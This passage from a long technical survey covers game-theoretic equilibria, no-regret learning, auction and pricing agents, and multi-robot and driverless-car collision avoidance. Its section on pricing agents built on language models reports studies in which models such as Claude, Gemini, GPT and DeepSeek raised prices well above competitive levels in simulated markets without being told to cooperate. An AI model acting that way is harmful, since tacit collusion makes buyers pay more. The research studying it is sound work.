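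The main work is solving the coalition games. Researchers have studied two-player mean-payoff games for decades, and whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists is still a major open problem, though the problem is known to be in both NP and coNP. In March 2026, Ohlmann wrote in *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* that no known deterministic algorithm took less than exponential time. On September 25, OpenAI published one that takes quasipolynomial time, which grows only slightly faster than polynomial time. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) gives an algorithm that takes polynomial time on average after small random changes to the rewards, so cases that are hard for that algorithm are rare, and small changes usually make them easy.

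Someone who knows the values can test a path but can't necessarily carry out the threats behind it. Dorfman and Zwick (2026) prove in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* that finding optimal strategies from the values is essentially as hard as solving the game from scratch, even for someone who already has an optimal strategy for one side.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

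In the signing example, Adélaïde may refuse to sign because Barthélémy plans never to sign. But if Adélaïde did sign, Barthélémy would lose money by sticking to that plan. Brice also describes a car park with an entrance too narrow for two cars, where the drivers have agreed on who goes first. If any driver jumps the queue, all the others are to stop forever. This is a Nash equilibrium, but the other drivers want to get home and wouldn't carry out the threat.

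A subgame-perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten defined in 1965, excludes such threats. The strategies must form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories in which someone has already deviated from the plan. In the signing example, only the equilibrium where both sign meets this condition.

The threat in repeated guard-or-raid also satisfies it. Once the victim raids every night, the original raider can do no better than guard and get 2. The victim gets 4 and has no reason to stop. The threat is easy to believe because the victim is better off after the peace breaks down than during it.

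The test for Nash equilibrium assumes the same enemy as worst-case design, a coalition that will do anything to harm one player. Brice's method for subgame-perfect equilibrium restricts this coalition in stages. The first stage calculates what each player can guarantee against a fully hostile coalition. In the next, the coalition may plan only paths that give every player at least their guarantee from the first stage, so the player it is punishing may be able to guarantee more. The calculation repeats until the guarantees stop changing.

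| Vertex | Hostile coalition | Coalition that respects the first numbers |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 1 |
| *b* | 1 | 1 |
| *c* | 1 | 1 |

In the signing example, Adélaïde's value at *a* rises from 0 to 1, because Barthélémy can no longer plan to wait at *b* forever. The numbers don't change after that, and staying at *a* now fails the test. Brice proves that, under the same conditions as before, a path is the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when it meets some set of numbers that another stage would leave unchanged.

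Each stage is a two-player game between Prover and Challenger. Prover proposes a path that meets everyone's current minimum, and Challenger either accepts it or leaves it at a vertex where the punished player moves. If Challenger leaves, Prover has to propose a new path from there. Challenger tries to raise the punished player's payoff, and Prover tries to lower it.

In mean-payoff games, the stages may go on forever, so Brice's algorithm guesses the final numbers and checks them. Deciding whether there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium with payoffs in a given range is NP-complete. Some mean-payoff games have no subgame-perfect equilibrium, and in those games designers have to settle for strategies where no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating after any history.

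### What the players have to know

A player that only guards against raids needs to know just its own payoffs, but one that wants to deter them also has to know the other player's. A punishment works only if the other player loses more from it than it gained from the raid. Orange, for example, can't push Blue's average down without knowing which newspapers Blue likes.

The players also have to find out who left the plan. The smart-grid paper's test requires everyone to see every action. *Nash equilibria in games over graphs equipped with a communication mechanism* (2019) studies players who see less and keep a list of suspects, which can only get shorter as they learn more. Until one suspect is left, their response has to leave no suspect better off than under the plan. If a player is raided and either of two neighbours could have done it, the victim may have to punish both, although one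 is innocent.

Finally, the players must all have the same equilibrium in mind. Suppose one neighbour thinks they have agreed to take turns raiding, and the other thinks they have agreed to guard every night. The first neighbour raids on the first night, and the other punishes this by raiding every night from then on. On the third night, the first neighbour expects to raid a guard but meets a raider, so they start raiding every night too. Both now get 0 forever, although either plan would have given them 3 each.

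The number of possible plans makes such a mismatch likely unless the designers talk to each other or follow a common standard.

### Finding an equilibrium in a matrix game

John Nash proved that every finite matrix game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, but finding one is difficult. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for games with several players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved the same for two-player games.

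PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. The model problem involves a directed graph in which every vertex has at most one edge coming in and at most one going out. The graph is too large to write down, but a short program computes the neighbours of any vertex. Given one vertex where a path begins, we have to find another vertex where a path begins or ends. There must be one, since the path from the given vertex has to end somewhere, but that end may be exponentially many steps away. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

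In two-player games, a standard method called the Lemke–Howson algorithm follows such a path from an artificial starting point to an equilibrium. Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*, use these paths to distinguish between equilibria. Except in degenerate games, each equilibrium has an index, which is +1 if paths end there and −1 if they begin there, and the indices add up to +1. In guard-or-raid, the two equilibria with a lone raider have index +1, so the mixed one has −1. Under a broad class of processes in which players adjust gradually, an isolated equilibrium can be stable only if its index is +1.

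A designer might therefore want only equilibria with index +1. Kontogiannis and colleagues prove that finding one is complete for the class PPADS, in which a solution must be the end of a path, not the start of another. This is at least as hard as finding an arbitrary equilibrium, and possibly harder.

Approximate equilibria are easier to find, but only if the approximation is crude. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching, with all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the best polynomial-time guarantees as an ε of about 0.31 for two players and 0.5 for three. In guard-or-raid, a guard who switches to raiding gains 1 out of a maximum of 4, or 0.25 after scaling. Two guards therefore meet the two-player guarantee, although they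 aren't in equilibrium.

As the number of players grows, the known guarantees approach 1, which every set of strategies satisfies. This is probably unavoidable. Deng and colleagues proved in October 2026 that for every ε below 1, there is a fixed number of players for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes roughly quasipolynomial time. Their proof assumes that the model problem for PPAD takes nearly exponential time.

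In 2026, preprints from OpenAI and from Anthropic's model Claude refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a similar assumption about a standard logic problem called 3-SAT. Deng and colleagues explain that this doesn't directly contradict the assumption about PPAD, which already allows for savings as large as those the preprints' algorithms achieve. OpenAI also proved the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture that year. An earlier result no longer has to assume that conjecture to show that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard even if a small share of the players may be dissatisfied, each player has only two actions, and each interacts with only three others.

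### Asking for a particular equilibrium

A designer usually wants an equilibrium in which the system does well. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a matrix game has an equilibrium in which a player receives at least a given payoff.

Brice recounts two results by Michael Ummels and Dominik Wojtczak on how randomness affects the problem of deciding whether a game on a graph has an equilibrium with payoffs in a given range. In mean-payoff games, the problem is NP-complete if players don't randomise and undecidable if they do. It is also undecidable when chance decides some of the moves, even if payoffs depend only on where the token ends up.

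Brice adds a case without randomness, the energy game, in which each player gains or loses energy with each move and wants never to run out. Players' energy levels can serve as the counters of a simple computer that adds 1, subtracts 1 and tests whether a counter is 0. Two players watch over each counter. If the first treats an empty counter as non-empty, she runs out of energy and would have done better to stay safely at the start. If she treats a non-empty counter as empty, the second player can leave for a vertex where he wins. In equilibrium, the players must therefore carry out the computation correctly. A fifth player loses exactly when the computation stops, so deciding whether an equilibrium has this outcome would mean deciding whether any given program ever stops.

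Worst-case thinking can make the problem easier again. Brice considers extreme pessimists, who judge a gamble only by its worst possible result, and extreme optimists, who judge it only by its best. A lottery that loses €100 with 99% probability and wins €10,000 otherwise is worth €1 on average, but −€100 to an extreme pessimist and €10,000 to an extreme optimist. If every player is one of these two types, deciding whether a game with chance moves has an equilibrium with payoffs in a given range is NP-complete instead of undecidable. Brice suggests that extreme pessimists are a good model of systems that must be completely secure, such as dams.

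### Checking finished agents

Checking whether a given set of strategies is an equilibrium is much easier than finding one. To check, we calculate each player's best reply with the other players' strategies fixed. If no player's best reply beats their current strategy, the strategies are an equilibrium. In a mean-payoff game, calculating a best reply takes polynomial time because it amounts to finding the best cycle in a graph. However, the graph has to include the memory of all the agents, so its size can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

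Several programs automate such work. Gambit computes equilibria of games written as matrices or trees. EVE checks whether agents with goals in temporal logic have an equilibrium, and whether a given property holds in some or all of their equilibria. PRISM-games can handle chance and simultaneous moves. The size of the input is often the first obstacle. A matrix game with ten players and ten actions each has ten billion outcomes, each with ten payoffs. But Brice notes that engineers often use exponential-time algorithms successfully, so a problem's complexity class is only a rough guide to what software can do.

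A designer who controls only one agent can check whether its strategy achieves a required payoff against every rational response by the others. Brice calls this rational verification. It is less demanding than worst-case design because the agent doesn't have to withstand opponents who harm themselves. But a strategy that leaves the others without any subgame-perfect response passes automatically, since there is no rational response to check. Brice closes this loophole by checking the strategy against responses that are as close to rational as the situation allows.

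## Learning algorithms built for hostile data, in auctions and pricing

Computing an equilibrium requires knowing every player's payoffs, but a learning algorithm can work without them. It tracks how well each of its own actions would have done so far and gradually shifts towards the better ones. Poker programs and bidding agents for online advertising often use such algorithms, whose standard guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses all the data.

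### A guarantee for any data

Suppose an algorithm chooses among *n* actions in each of *T* rounds. Each action brings a loss between 0 and 1, which the algorithm sees only after the round. Regret compares the algorithm's total loss with that of the best single action in hindsight:

regret = total loss of the algorithm − total loss of the best fixed action

For a no-regret algorithm, the average regret per round approaches zero as the rounds go on, whatever the losses are. The standard example is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge:

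1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Choose an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After the round, look up the loss that each action would have brought.
4. Multiply each action's weight by *e*^(−η × its loss) and go back to step 2.

The designer chooses the learning rate η, a small positive number. To prove the guarantee, we follow the sum of the weights, which starts at *n*. Each round multiplies this sum by at most *e*^(−η × expected loss + η²/8). At the end, the sum is still at least the weight of the best action, which is *e*^(−η × that action's total loss). Taking logarithms gives

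regret ≤ (ln *n*)/η + η*T*/8

If η is √(8 ln *n* / *T*), the right-hand side equals √(*T* ln *n* / 2). With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the algorithm loses at most about 107 more than the best action, or 0.011 per round.

Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, recall that no algorithm can improve on this rate against an adversary. If the adversary sets each loss to 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss, any algorithm expects to lose *T*/2, but the luckiest action will do better by an amount of order √*T*.

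In a repeated game, a no-regret algorithm guarantees nearly as much per round as a maximin strategy. Whatever the opponent has done, some fixed action would have earned at least the maximin guarantee on average, and the algorithm earns almost as much as that action. If the opponent turns out to be harmless, the algorithm can adapt and earn more.

Because they adapt, two learners can't settle on the truce in which both guard every night. In the guard-or-raid game, a learner whose neighbour always guards soon finds that raiding pays more, so it would regret not having raided. When two learners start with equal weights, guarding at first pays 2.5 and raiding 2, so both guard more often until they reach the mixed equilibrium, where each guards two nights in three. They stay there only while they remain identical. If one guards slightly less, guarding becomes more attractive to the other, which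 makes raiding more attractive to the first, until one raids and the other guards.

### When learners meet

A learner with a small learning rate changes its behaviour slowly, so its opponent's data also changes slowly. Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015) used this to reduce regret in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*. Their algorithms use the latest observation both as data and as a prediction of the next observation. Optimistic Hedge, the version for multiplicative weights, does this by counting the last loss twice.

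The regret of such an algorithm is at most a constant, plus a term that grows when its losses change, minus a term that grows when its own strategy changes. A player's losses change only when the other players change their strategies. When we add up all the players' regrets, the negative terms cancel the positive ones, so the total stays below a constant however long they play. Each player's own regret grows at most in proportion to *T*^(1/4). Over a million rounds that is about 32, compared with 1,000 for √*T*, ignoring constant factors. Syrgkanis and colleagues also modified the algorithm to keep a guarantee of nearly √*T* against enemies, by lowering its learning rate whenever its data varies more than expected.

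Later work improved the bound for individual players. A 2021 result lowered it to order log⁴ *T*. At a million rounds, log⁴ *T* is about 36,000 and √*T* is 1,000, so the newer bound is better only in much longer games. In September 2026, *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* reduced it to log *T*, which is about 14 at a million rounds. Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, then proved that with a suitable learning rate the regret stays below a constant however long the game runs, though the proof does not give the constant's size.

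Dagan and colleagues showed in November that the answer depends on the number of players. For two players with *n* actions each, the regret never exceeds a constant of order *n* log *n*. With the same learning rate and a large enough *n*, one player's regret grows in proportion to *T* in some three-player games, so that player's average regret never vanishes.

Predicting that the next round will resemble the last one helps when losses rise and fall slowly, but hurts when they complete a cycle in fewer than six rounds. In the three-player game that Dagan and colleagues constructed, two players fall into a four-round cycle, and the third keeps predicting wrongly. This can't happen with two players, because each player's losses change only in response to its own moves. With more than two players, designers can still get regret of order log *T* if they know the number of rounds in advance and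 choose a smaller learning rate. Ha also lists more elaborate algorithms whose regret stays bounded for any number of players.

### Averages that settle and play that doesn't

If every player has vanishing regret, the distribution of their joint play over all rounds approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Ha recalls that the most any player could still gain this way is exactly the largest regret divided by *T*.

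In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's average strategy then approaches an equilibrium strategy. But the strategies they use from round to round may behave quite differently. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. In the only equilibrium, both choose heads half the time.

Suppose both use multiplicative weights with η = 0.5, and Row starts with a slight preference for heads.

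| Rounds played | Row's chance of heads | Column's chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 11 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| 19 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 23 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| 28 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 34 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Because Row favours heads, Column moves towards tails. Row follows, and Column moves back towards heads. Each loop is wider than the last. Yet over these 34 rounds, Row's chance of playing heads averages 0.50 and Column's averages 0.57.

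Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied a version in which the players adjust continuously. Multiplicative weights keeps *x*(1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *y*) constant, where *x* and *y* are the two players' chances of choosing heads. This product is largest at the equilibrium, so players who start elsewhere circle around it without reaching it. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This holds for a large family of learning rules, even if the two players use different ones.

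When the players adjust in steps, each step carries them slightly outwards, as in the table. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that play moves away from any equilibrium that uses all the actions, even if the steps shrink over time. According to *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020), play then fluctuates erratically near the boundary, where some actions have almost no chance of being chosen. With a fixed learning rate, multiplicative weights is also chaotic in zero-sum games. Tiny differences in the accumulated payoffs grow exponentially, so an observer who knows those payoffs only approximately can't predict play far ahead. Optimistic methods avoid this in zero-sum games with a single equilibrium, where the actual play converges too, though not always quickly.

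### Why no rule always finds an equilibrium

The failure extends beyond multiplicative weights. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments may depend on everyone's behaviour and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. A designer who knows only the agent's own goal has to use such a rule. In 2003, they proved that no uncoupled rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game if the rule is smooth, uses no randomness and responds only to the current strategies.

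A three-player version of matching pennies illustrates the main idea. The players form a circle, and each player's payoff depends only on their own coin and the previous player's. The first two players want to match the previous player's coin and the third wants to differ from it, so in the only equilibrium everyone chooses heads half the time.

Suppose player 1 already does so. Player 2 is then indifferent, and whatever player 2 is doing could be part of an equilibrium in another game, where the other two players have different payoffs. An uncoupled rule can't distinguish the two games, and it must stay put at an equilibrium, so it must leave player 2's strategy unchanged. Near the equilibrium, each player's speed of adjustment therefore depends only on how far the player before them is from one half. If *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ are these distances, their rates of change are

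*d*₁′ = *a* *d*₃,  *d*₂′ = *b* *d*₁,  *d*₃′ = *c* *d*₂

for some constants *a*, *b* and *c*. The solutions are combinations of terms *e*^(λ*t*) with λ³ = *abc*. Every non-zero number has a complex cube root with a positive real part, so almost any small deviation from the equilibrium grows.

Hart and Mas-Colell later got around the theorem by constructing rules with randomness and a short memory that stay close to an equilibrium most of the time. Jason Milionis, Christos Papadimitriou and others proved in 2023 that in some games, no rule without randomness or memory leads to an equilibrium from every starting point, even if the players know everyone's payoffs.

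Gabriel Andrade, Rafael Frongillo and Georgios Piliouras found that the continuous form of multiplicative weights can carry out any computation in a suitably chosen game. So no algorithm can decide in general whether the players will ever reach a given set of strategies, as is also true of piecewise linear maps in two dimensions. The results on averages still hold in all these games, but most games have many coarse correlated equilibria, so those results alone may allow a wide range of prices and profits.

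### Bidding agents and their users

Many advertisers tell a software agent how much a click is worth to them and let it bid in thousands of auctions. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) asked whether users should report their true values to their agents.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A person who bids directly can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated two agents that use multiplicative weights, bidding for users who value the item at 1 and 0.5. If both bid truthfully, the first user would pay 0.5. In the simulation, the first user won almost every auction and paid about 0.27 on average.

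The price is low because the weaker agent stops learning. Once the stronger agent always bids above 0.5, every bid the weaker one might place loses and earns nothing. The weights on those bids stop changing, so the weaker agent keeps spreading its bids between 0 and 0.5.

This gives users a reason to lie. A user with a value of 0.4 who tells the truth loses to a rival with a value of 0.5 and gains nothing. If the user claims a value of 1, the agent wins almost every time at an average price of 0.27, and the user gains 0.13 per auction.

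In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bids, so the stronger agent learns to bid as little as it can while still winning. If its bid falls below 0.5, the weaker agent can win at a profit by bidding slightly more. The weaker agent therefore keeps learning, and the price ends up close to 0.5. The users are in effect in a second-price auction with truthful bids, so neither gains by lying. Kolumbus and Nisan proved this for agents that rarely choose actions with poor past records, provided the bids converge.

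Other no-regret agents can keep the price low even in a first-price auction. Suppose two users both value the item at 1, and their agents bid the same amount as each other in every auction, choosing 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often. Each wins half the time and gains about 0.271 per auction. An agent that always bid just above one of these numbers would gain at most 0.27, so neither has any regret. The average price is 0.46, although competition would push it close to 1. Two agents can follow such a schedule and return to ordinary learning if the other departs from it, much as players use threats to sustain an equilibrium.

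The seller can lose much of its revenue when users misreport their values to their agents. Kolumbus and Nisan also simulated an auction of two advertising slots between two users with equal values, where winners pay their own bids. The seller gets 33% of the total value in the Nash equilibrium and 31% when both users report their values truthfully to their agents. When each user chooses the best report given the other's, one exaggerates as much as possible, the other understates somewhat, and the seller gets only 11%.

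### High prices without threats

Sellers who avoid undercutting each other can likewise cost buyers money. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers who have no costs and may charge any price up to 1. The cheaper seller gets all the customers. In equilibrium, both charge close to zero, because each would otherwise undercut the other. A hostile rival can therefore hold a cautious seller's profit close to zero.

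Suppose the first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, and the second draws its price at random between 0 and 1 in every round, whatever the first seller does. If the first seller charges *p*, it makes the sale with probability 1 − *p* and earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average, so it learns to charge 1/2 and earns 1/4. The second seller makes the sale whenever its price is below 1/2 and earns 1/8 on average. Buyers pay 3/8 on average.

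The second seller can do better with a different distribution, in which it charges more than *p* with probability *c*/*p*, for every *p* between *c* and 1, and charges exactly 1 with probability *c*. The first seller then earns *c* at any price in that range. By putting slightly more probability at the top, the second seller can make the first prefer a price just below 1. The second seller's own profit is *c* ln(1/*c*), which is highest at *c* = 1/*e*. Both sellers then earn 1/*e*, or about 0.37, and buyers pay about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same figures numerically for up to 200 possible prices.

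Economists have usually held that high prices require either threats or a failure to maximise profit. Here the second seller can't threaten anyone, because its prices never respond to the first seller's. And if the first seller has no swap regret, neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another algorithm. Having no swap regret is a stricter standard, which also requires that the seller could not have earned noticeably more by following a rule such as "charge 0.5 whenever you charged 0.6".

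Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that prices fall to the competitive level if both sellers use multiplicative weights. But their bound on the time this takes contains the factor *k*^(3*k*), where *k* is the number of possible prices. With 20 prices, that factor is about 10⁷⁸, so the theorem does not guarantee low prices within any useful time.

A regulator could inspect each seller's regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) gives an example in which both sellers have vanishing ordinary regret and still charge high prices. High prices are impossible if both have vanishing swap regret, which the paper calls calibrated regret. Such an audit would flag the seller with the fixed distribution, because it could have earned more by undercutting the learner's actual prices.

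Whether to call this collusion depends partly on the definition. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes collusion as the narrower case of anti-competitive pricing, in which several firms jointly sustain high prices. Sellers can also reach high prices by using a wrong model of demand, as in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), and buyers pay too much in either case.

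### Pricing agents built on language models

Most early experiments on algorithmic collusion used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that needs long training and may be rare in real pricing. Language models can set prices without that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two of them compete in a simulated market. Each model saw all past prices and its own sales, and was told to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention cooperation or retaliation, and the models could not communicate. Prices still rose quickly and consistently above the competitive level. An August 2026 version of the paper reports the same for GPT-5.2.

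Fish and colleagues also tested whether concern about price wars kept prices high. They returned a simulation to an earlier point, replaced the model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and resumed it. The model then set substantially higher prices. Sellers in this market, much like cautious agents that guard without attacking, refrain from undercutting each other partly to avoid being undercut themselves, and buyers pay more as a result.

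Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that differences between sellers often weaken this collusion. They used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the number of sellers, their instructions and their data.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two that value long-run profit | 22% |
| One that values long-run profit, one that values only immediate profit | 10% |
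| Two with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| Three that value long-run profit | 36% |
| Four that value long-run profit | 11% |
| Five that value long-run profit | 3% |

A larger and a smaller model together still raised prices by 21%, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, combined models from four companies in markets with four sellers. Lee used each company's cheapest model, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and ran every combination 20 times, with 200 periods in each run. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. In the table, 0% is the profit sellers would earn under competition and 100% is the profit they would earn as a monopoly.

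| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

Four Claude sellers charged over 40% more than the competitive price, while four sellers in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues charged only 11% more. The two markets differ in several ways, but a regulator can't count on four sellers being enough to keep prices down. Mixing models isn't a reliable remedy either, since mixed markets as a group were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. Lee reports a significant reduction in the market with one seller using each model, but it is not significant after correcting for the seven mixed markets tested.

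The high prices don't seem to depend on sellers reliably punishing undercutting. If three sellers charge the monopoly price, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50, which leaves the others with 0.08 each. After the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by cutting their own price only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%, so they were easy to exploit. In mixed markets, DeepSeek sellers earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT.

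The GPT sellers mostly set prices close to their rivals' without calculating profits, so prices drifted toward those of whichever seller had moved last. In 14 of the 20 runs with four GPT sellers, prices ended well above the monopoly level. On average, the sellers earned less than they would have under competition.

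## Cautious robots and driverless cars that meet each other

Customers pay higher prices when pricing agents avoid a price war, but when robots or cars avoid a collision, the result is usually delay, because a machine that can't find a safe move can nearly always stop. Stopping can leave every machine waiting for the others, a problem that a designer can miss by considering one machine at a time.

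### The freezing robot

A robot crossing a busy room has to plan several seconds ahead, so it needs a forecast of where everyone will be. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the freezing robot problem, in which existing planners classify every way forward as unsafe once a crowd becomes complicated enough. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, even though a usable path typically exists.

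Planners commonly predict each person's movements separately. They assume that a person will keep roughly the same velocity, and the area where the person might be grows with every second of the forecast. If the planner knows a person's velocity to within half a metre per second, then four seconds ahead that person could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 2 metres, an area of about 12.6 square metres. Two such circles add up to more than the 20-square-metre area in which Trautman later tested a robot. A robot that has to avoid every place a person might go is hardly better off than one surrounded by hostile people, even though its planner doesn't assume that anyone is hostile.

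In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) argues that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person will walk. If several people approach shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap. People normally make room for someone coming the other way, but a forecast that ignores their reactions to the robot leaves this out. In one test, the robot moved so far to avoid people that it hit a wall, while the people passed between one another. Trautman points out that if everyone in a room planned like this robot, they would all try to move along the wall.

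Trautman's solution is to predict everyone together, including the robot. The model starts with a separate forecast for each of them. It then multiplies the probability of every combination of paths by a factor for each pair and each moment:

1 − α*e*^(−*d*/(2*h*²))

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model penalises closeness. If α is 1, any combination in which two paths meet has probability zero. So in the most likely combinations, the people and the robot all bend their paths a little. The robot takes the first step of its path in the most likely combination, then observes the scene again and repeats the calculation.

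Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this in a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, the robot completed 488 runs of 6 metres between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than twice as often as the basic joint model, and more than three times as often as an extended version that allowed for several possible destinations per person. The extended version did about as well as human operators with a remote control, even at nearly one person per square metre. A widely used type of planner that only reacts to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

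An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot on every run, which probably affected how people behaved, though this was true for all the planners. People also had to notice the robot before they could make room for it. The first version, with a laptop on top, was nearly invisible in a crowd, so the researchers built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

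The joint model offers no guarantee if people don't react as predicted, and it takes a lot of computation. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017), covering the possible joint movements of *n* agents over *T* steps takes on the order of 2^(2*nT*) samples, or about 10³⁰ for five agents and ten steps. The cafeteria robot used far fewer samples and considered only the five people most likely to collide with it.

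### Two robots that swerve together

If the others are robots too, their designers can specify how they share the work of avoiding each other. Many robots use velocity obstacles. The velocity obstacle that one robot creates for another is the set of velocities at which the second would hit the first if the first kept its current velocity. In each planning cycle, a robot chooses a velocity outside this set, as close as possible to its preferred velocity.

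This works well around objects that don't react. *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, 2008) explains why it works badly when both robots do it. Suppose two round robots, each a metre wide and moving at 1 metre per second, approach head-on with their centres about 5 metres apart. If each moves to its own right, their sideways speeds must add up to about 0.4 metres per second for them to miss each other. The table gives each robot's sideways speed and ignores the small changes in position between cycles.

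| Cycle | Each assumes the other won't react | Each does half |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the middle column, each robot at first swerves far enough to avoid the collision by itself, so together they swerve twice as much as necessary. In the next cycle, the other's swerve is enough to prevent a collision, so each robot returns to its preferred straight line. This puts them back on a collision course, and both swerve again. The robots oscillate even though they chose matching sides from the start, unlike two people who keep blocking each other in a corridor because they can't settle on a side.

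The remedy from van den Berg and colleagues is for each robot to choose the average of its current velocity and one outside the velocity obstacle. A robot that is going straight averages 0 and 0.4 and so moves sideways at 0.2. It doesn't then go back, because a robot with velocity *v* may switch to *v*′ only if 2*v*′ − *v* lies outside the velocity obstacle. If it returned to the straight line, the sideways part of 2*v*′ − *v* would be 2 × 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. Adding the other robot's 0.2 gives 0, which is less than the 0.4 needed to avoid a collision. If it stays at 0.2, the sideways part is 2 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2, and adding the other robot's 0.2 gives exactly 0.4.

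Van den Berg and colleagues prove that two robots that follow this rule and change their velocities as little as possible will choose matching sides and avoid each other without oscillating. The shares needn't be equal as long as they add up to 1, so a robot with priority could do 30% of the avoiding and leave 70% to the other.

The rule is less safe if the other robot doesn't react. In that case, the robot in the example would move sideways at 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35, and might not swerve enough in time. Van den Berg and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary velocity obstacle for things that don't react, such as a passing car in one of their simulations. But this requires a robot to distinguish objects that react from those that don't.

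In another simulation, twelve robots started on a circle and each had to reach the opposite point. Their paths were chaotic and full of oscillations with ordinary velocity obstacles, but smooth and free of collisions with the reciprocal rule. The method could also steer 1,000 simulated robots in real time. Snape, van den Berg and colleagues later applied a modified version to real iRobot Create robots.

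In a dense enough crowd, the rule may forbid every velocity a robot can reach, much as the cafeteria planner could run out of safe paths. The program then gives each velocity a penalty and chooses the lowest:

penalty = *w* / (time to collision) + (difference from the preferred velocity)

The designer sets *w*, which determines how cautious the robot is. A robot with this rule doesn't have to freeze, but it may choose a velocity that the safety proof doesn't cover.

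### A safe distance between cars

Cars move much faster, so their designers are less willing to accept such exceptions. Yet Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) explain in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that a car can meet a strict worst-case standard only by staying in the car park. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it. A car surrounded by others has no such action, because any of them could drive into it.

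Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed an alternative called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It still prepares for the worst, but only for the worst that a car can reasonably expect from other road users. It turns five rules into mathematics:

- Don't hit someone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
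- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

For the first rule, suppose the front car brakes suddenly. The rear car may still be accelerating until it responds, and may then brake less sharply than the front car. The minimum safe distance is

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

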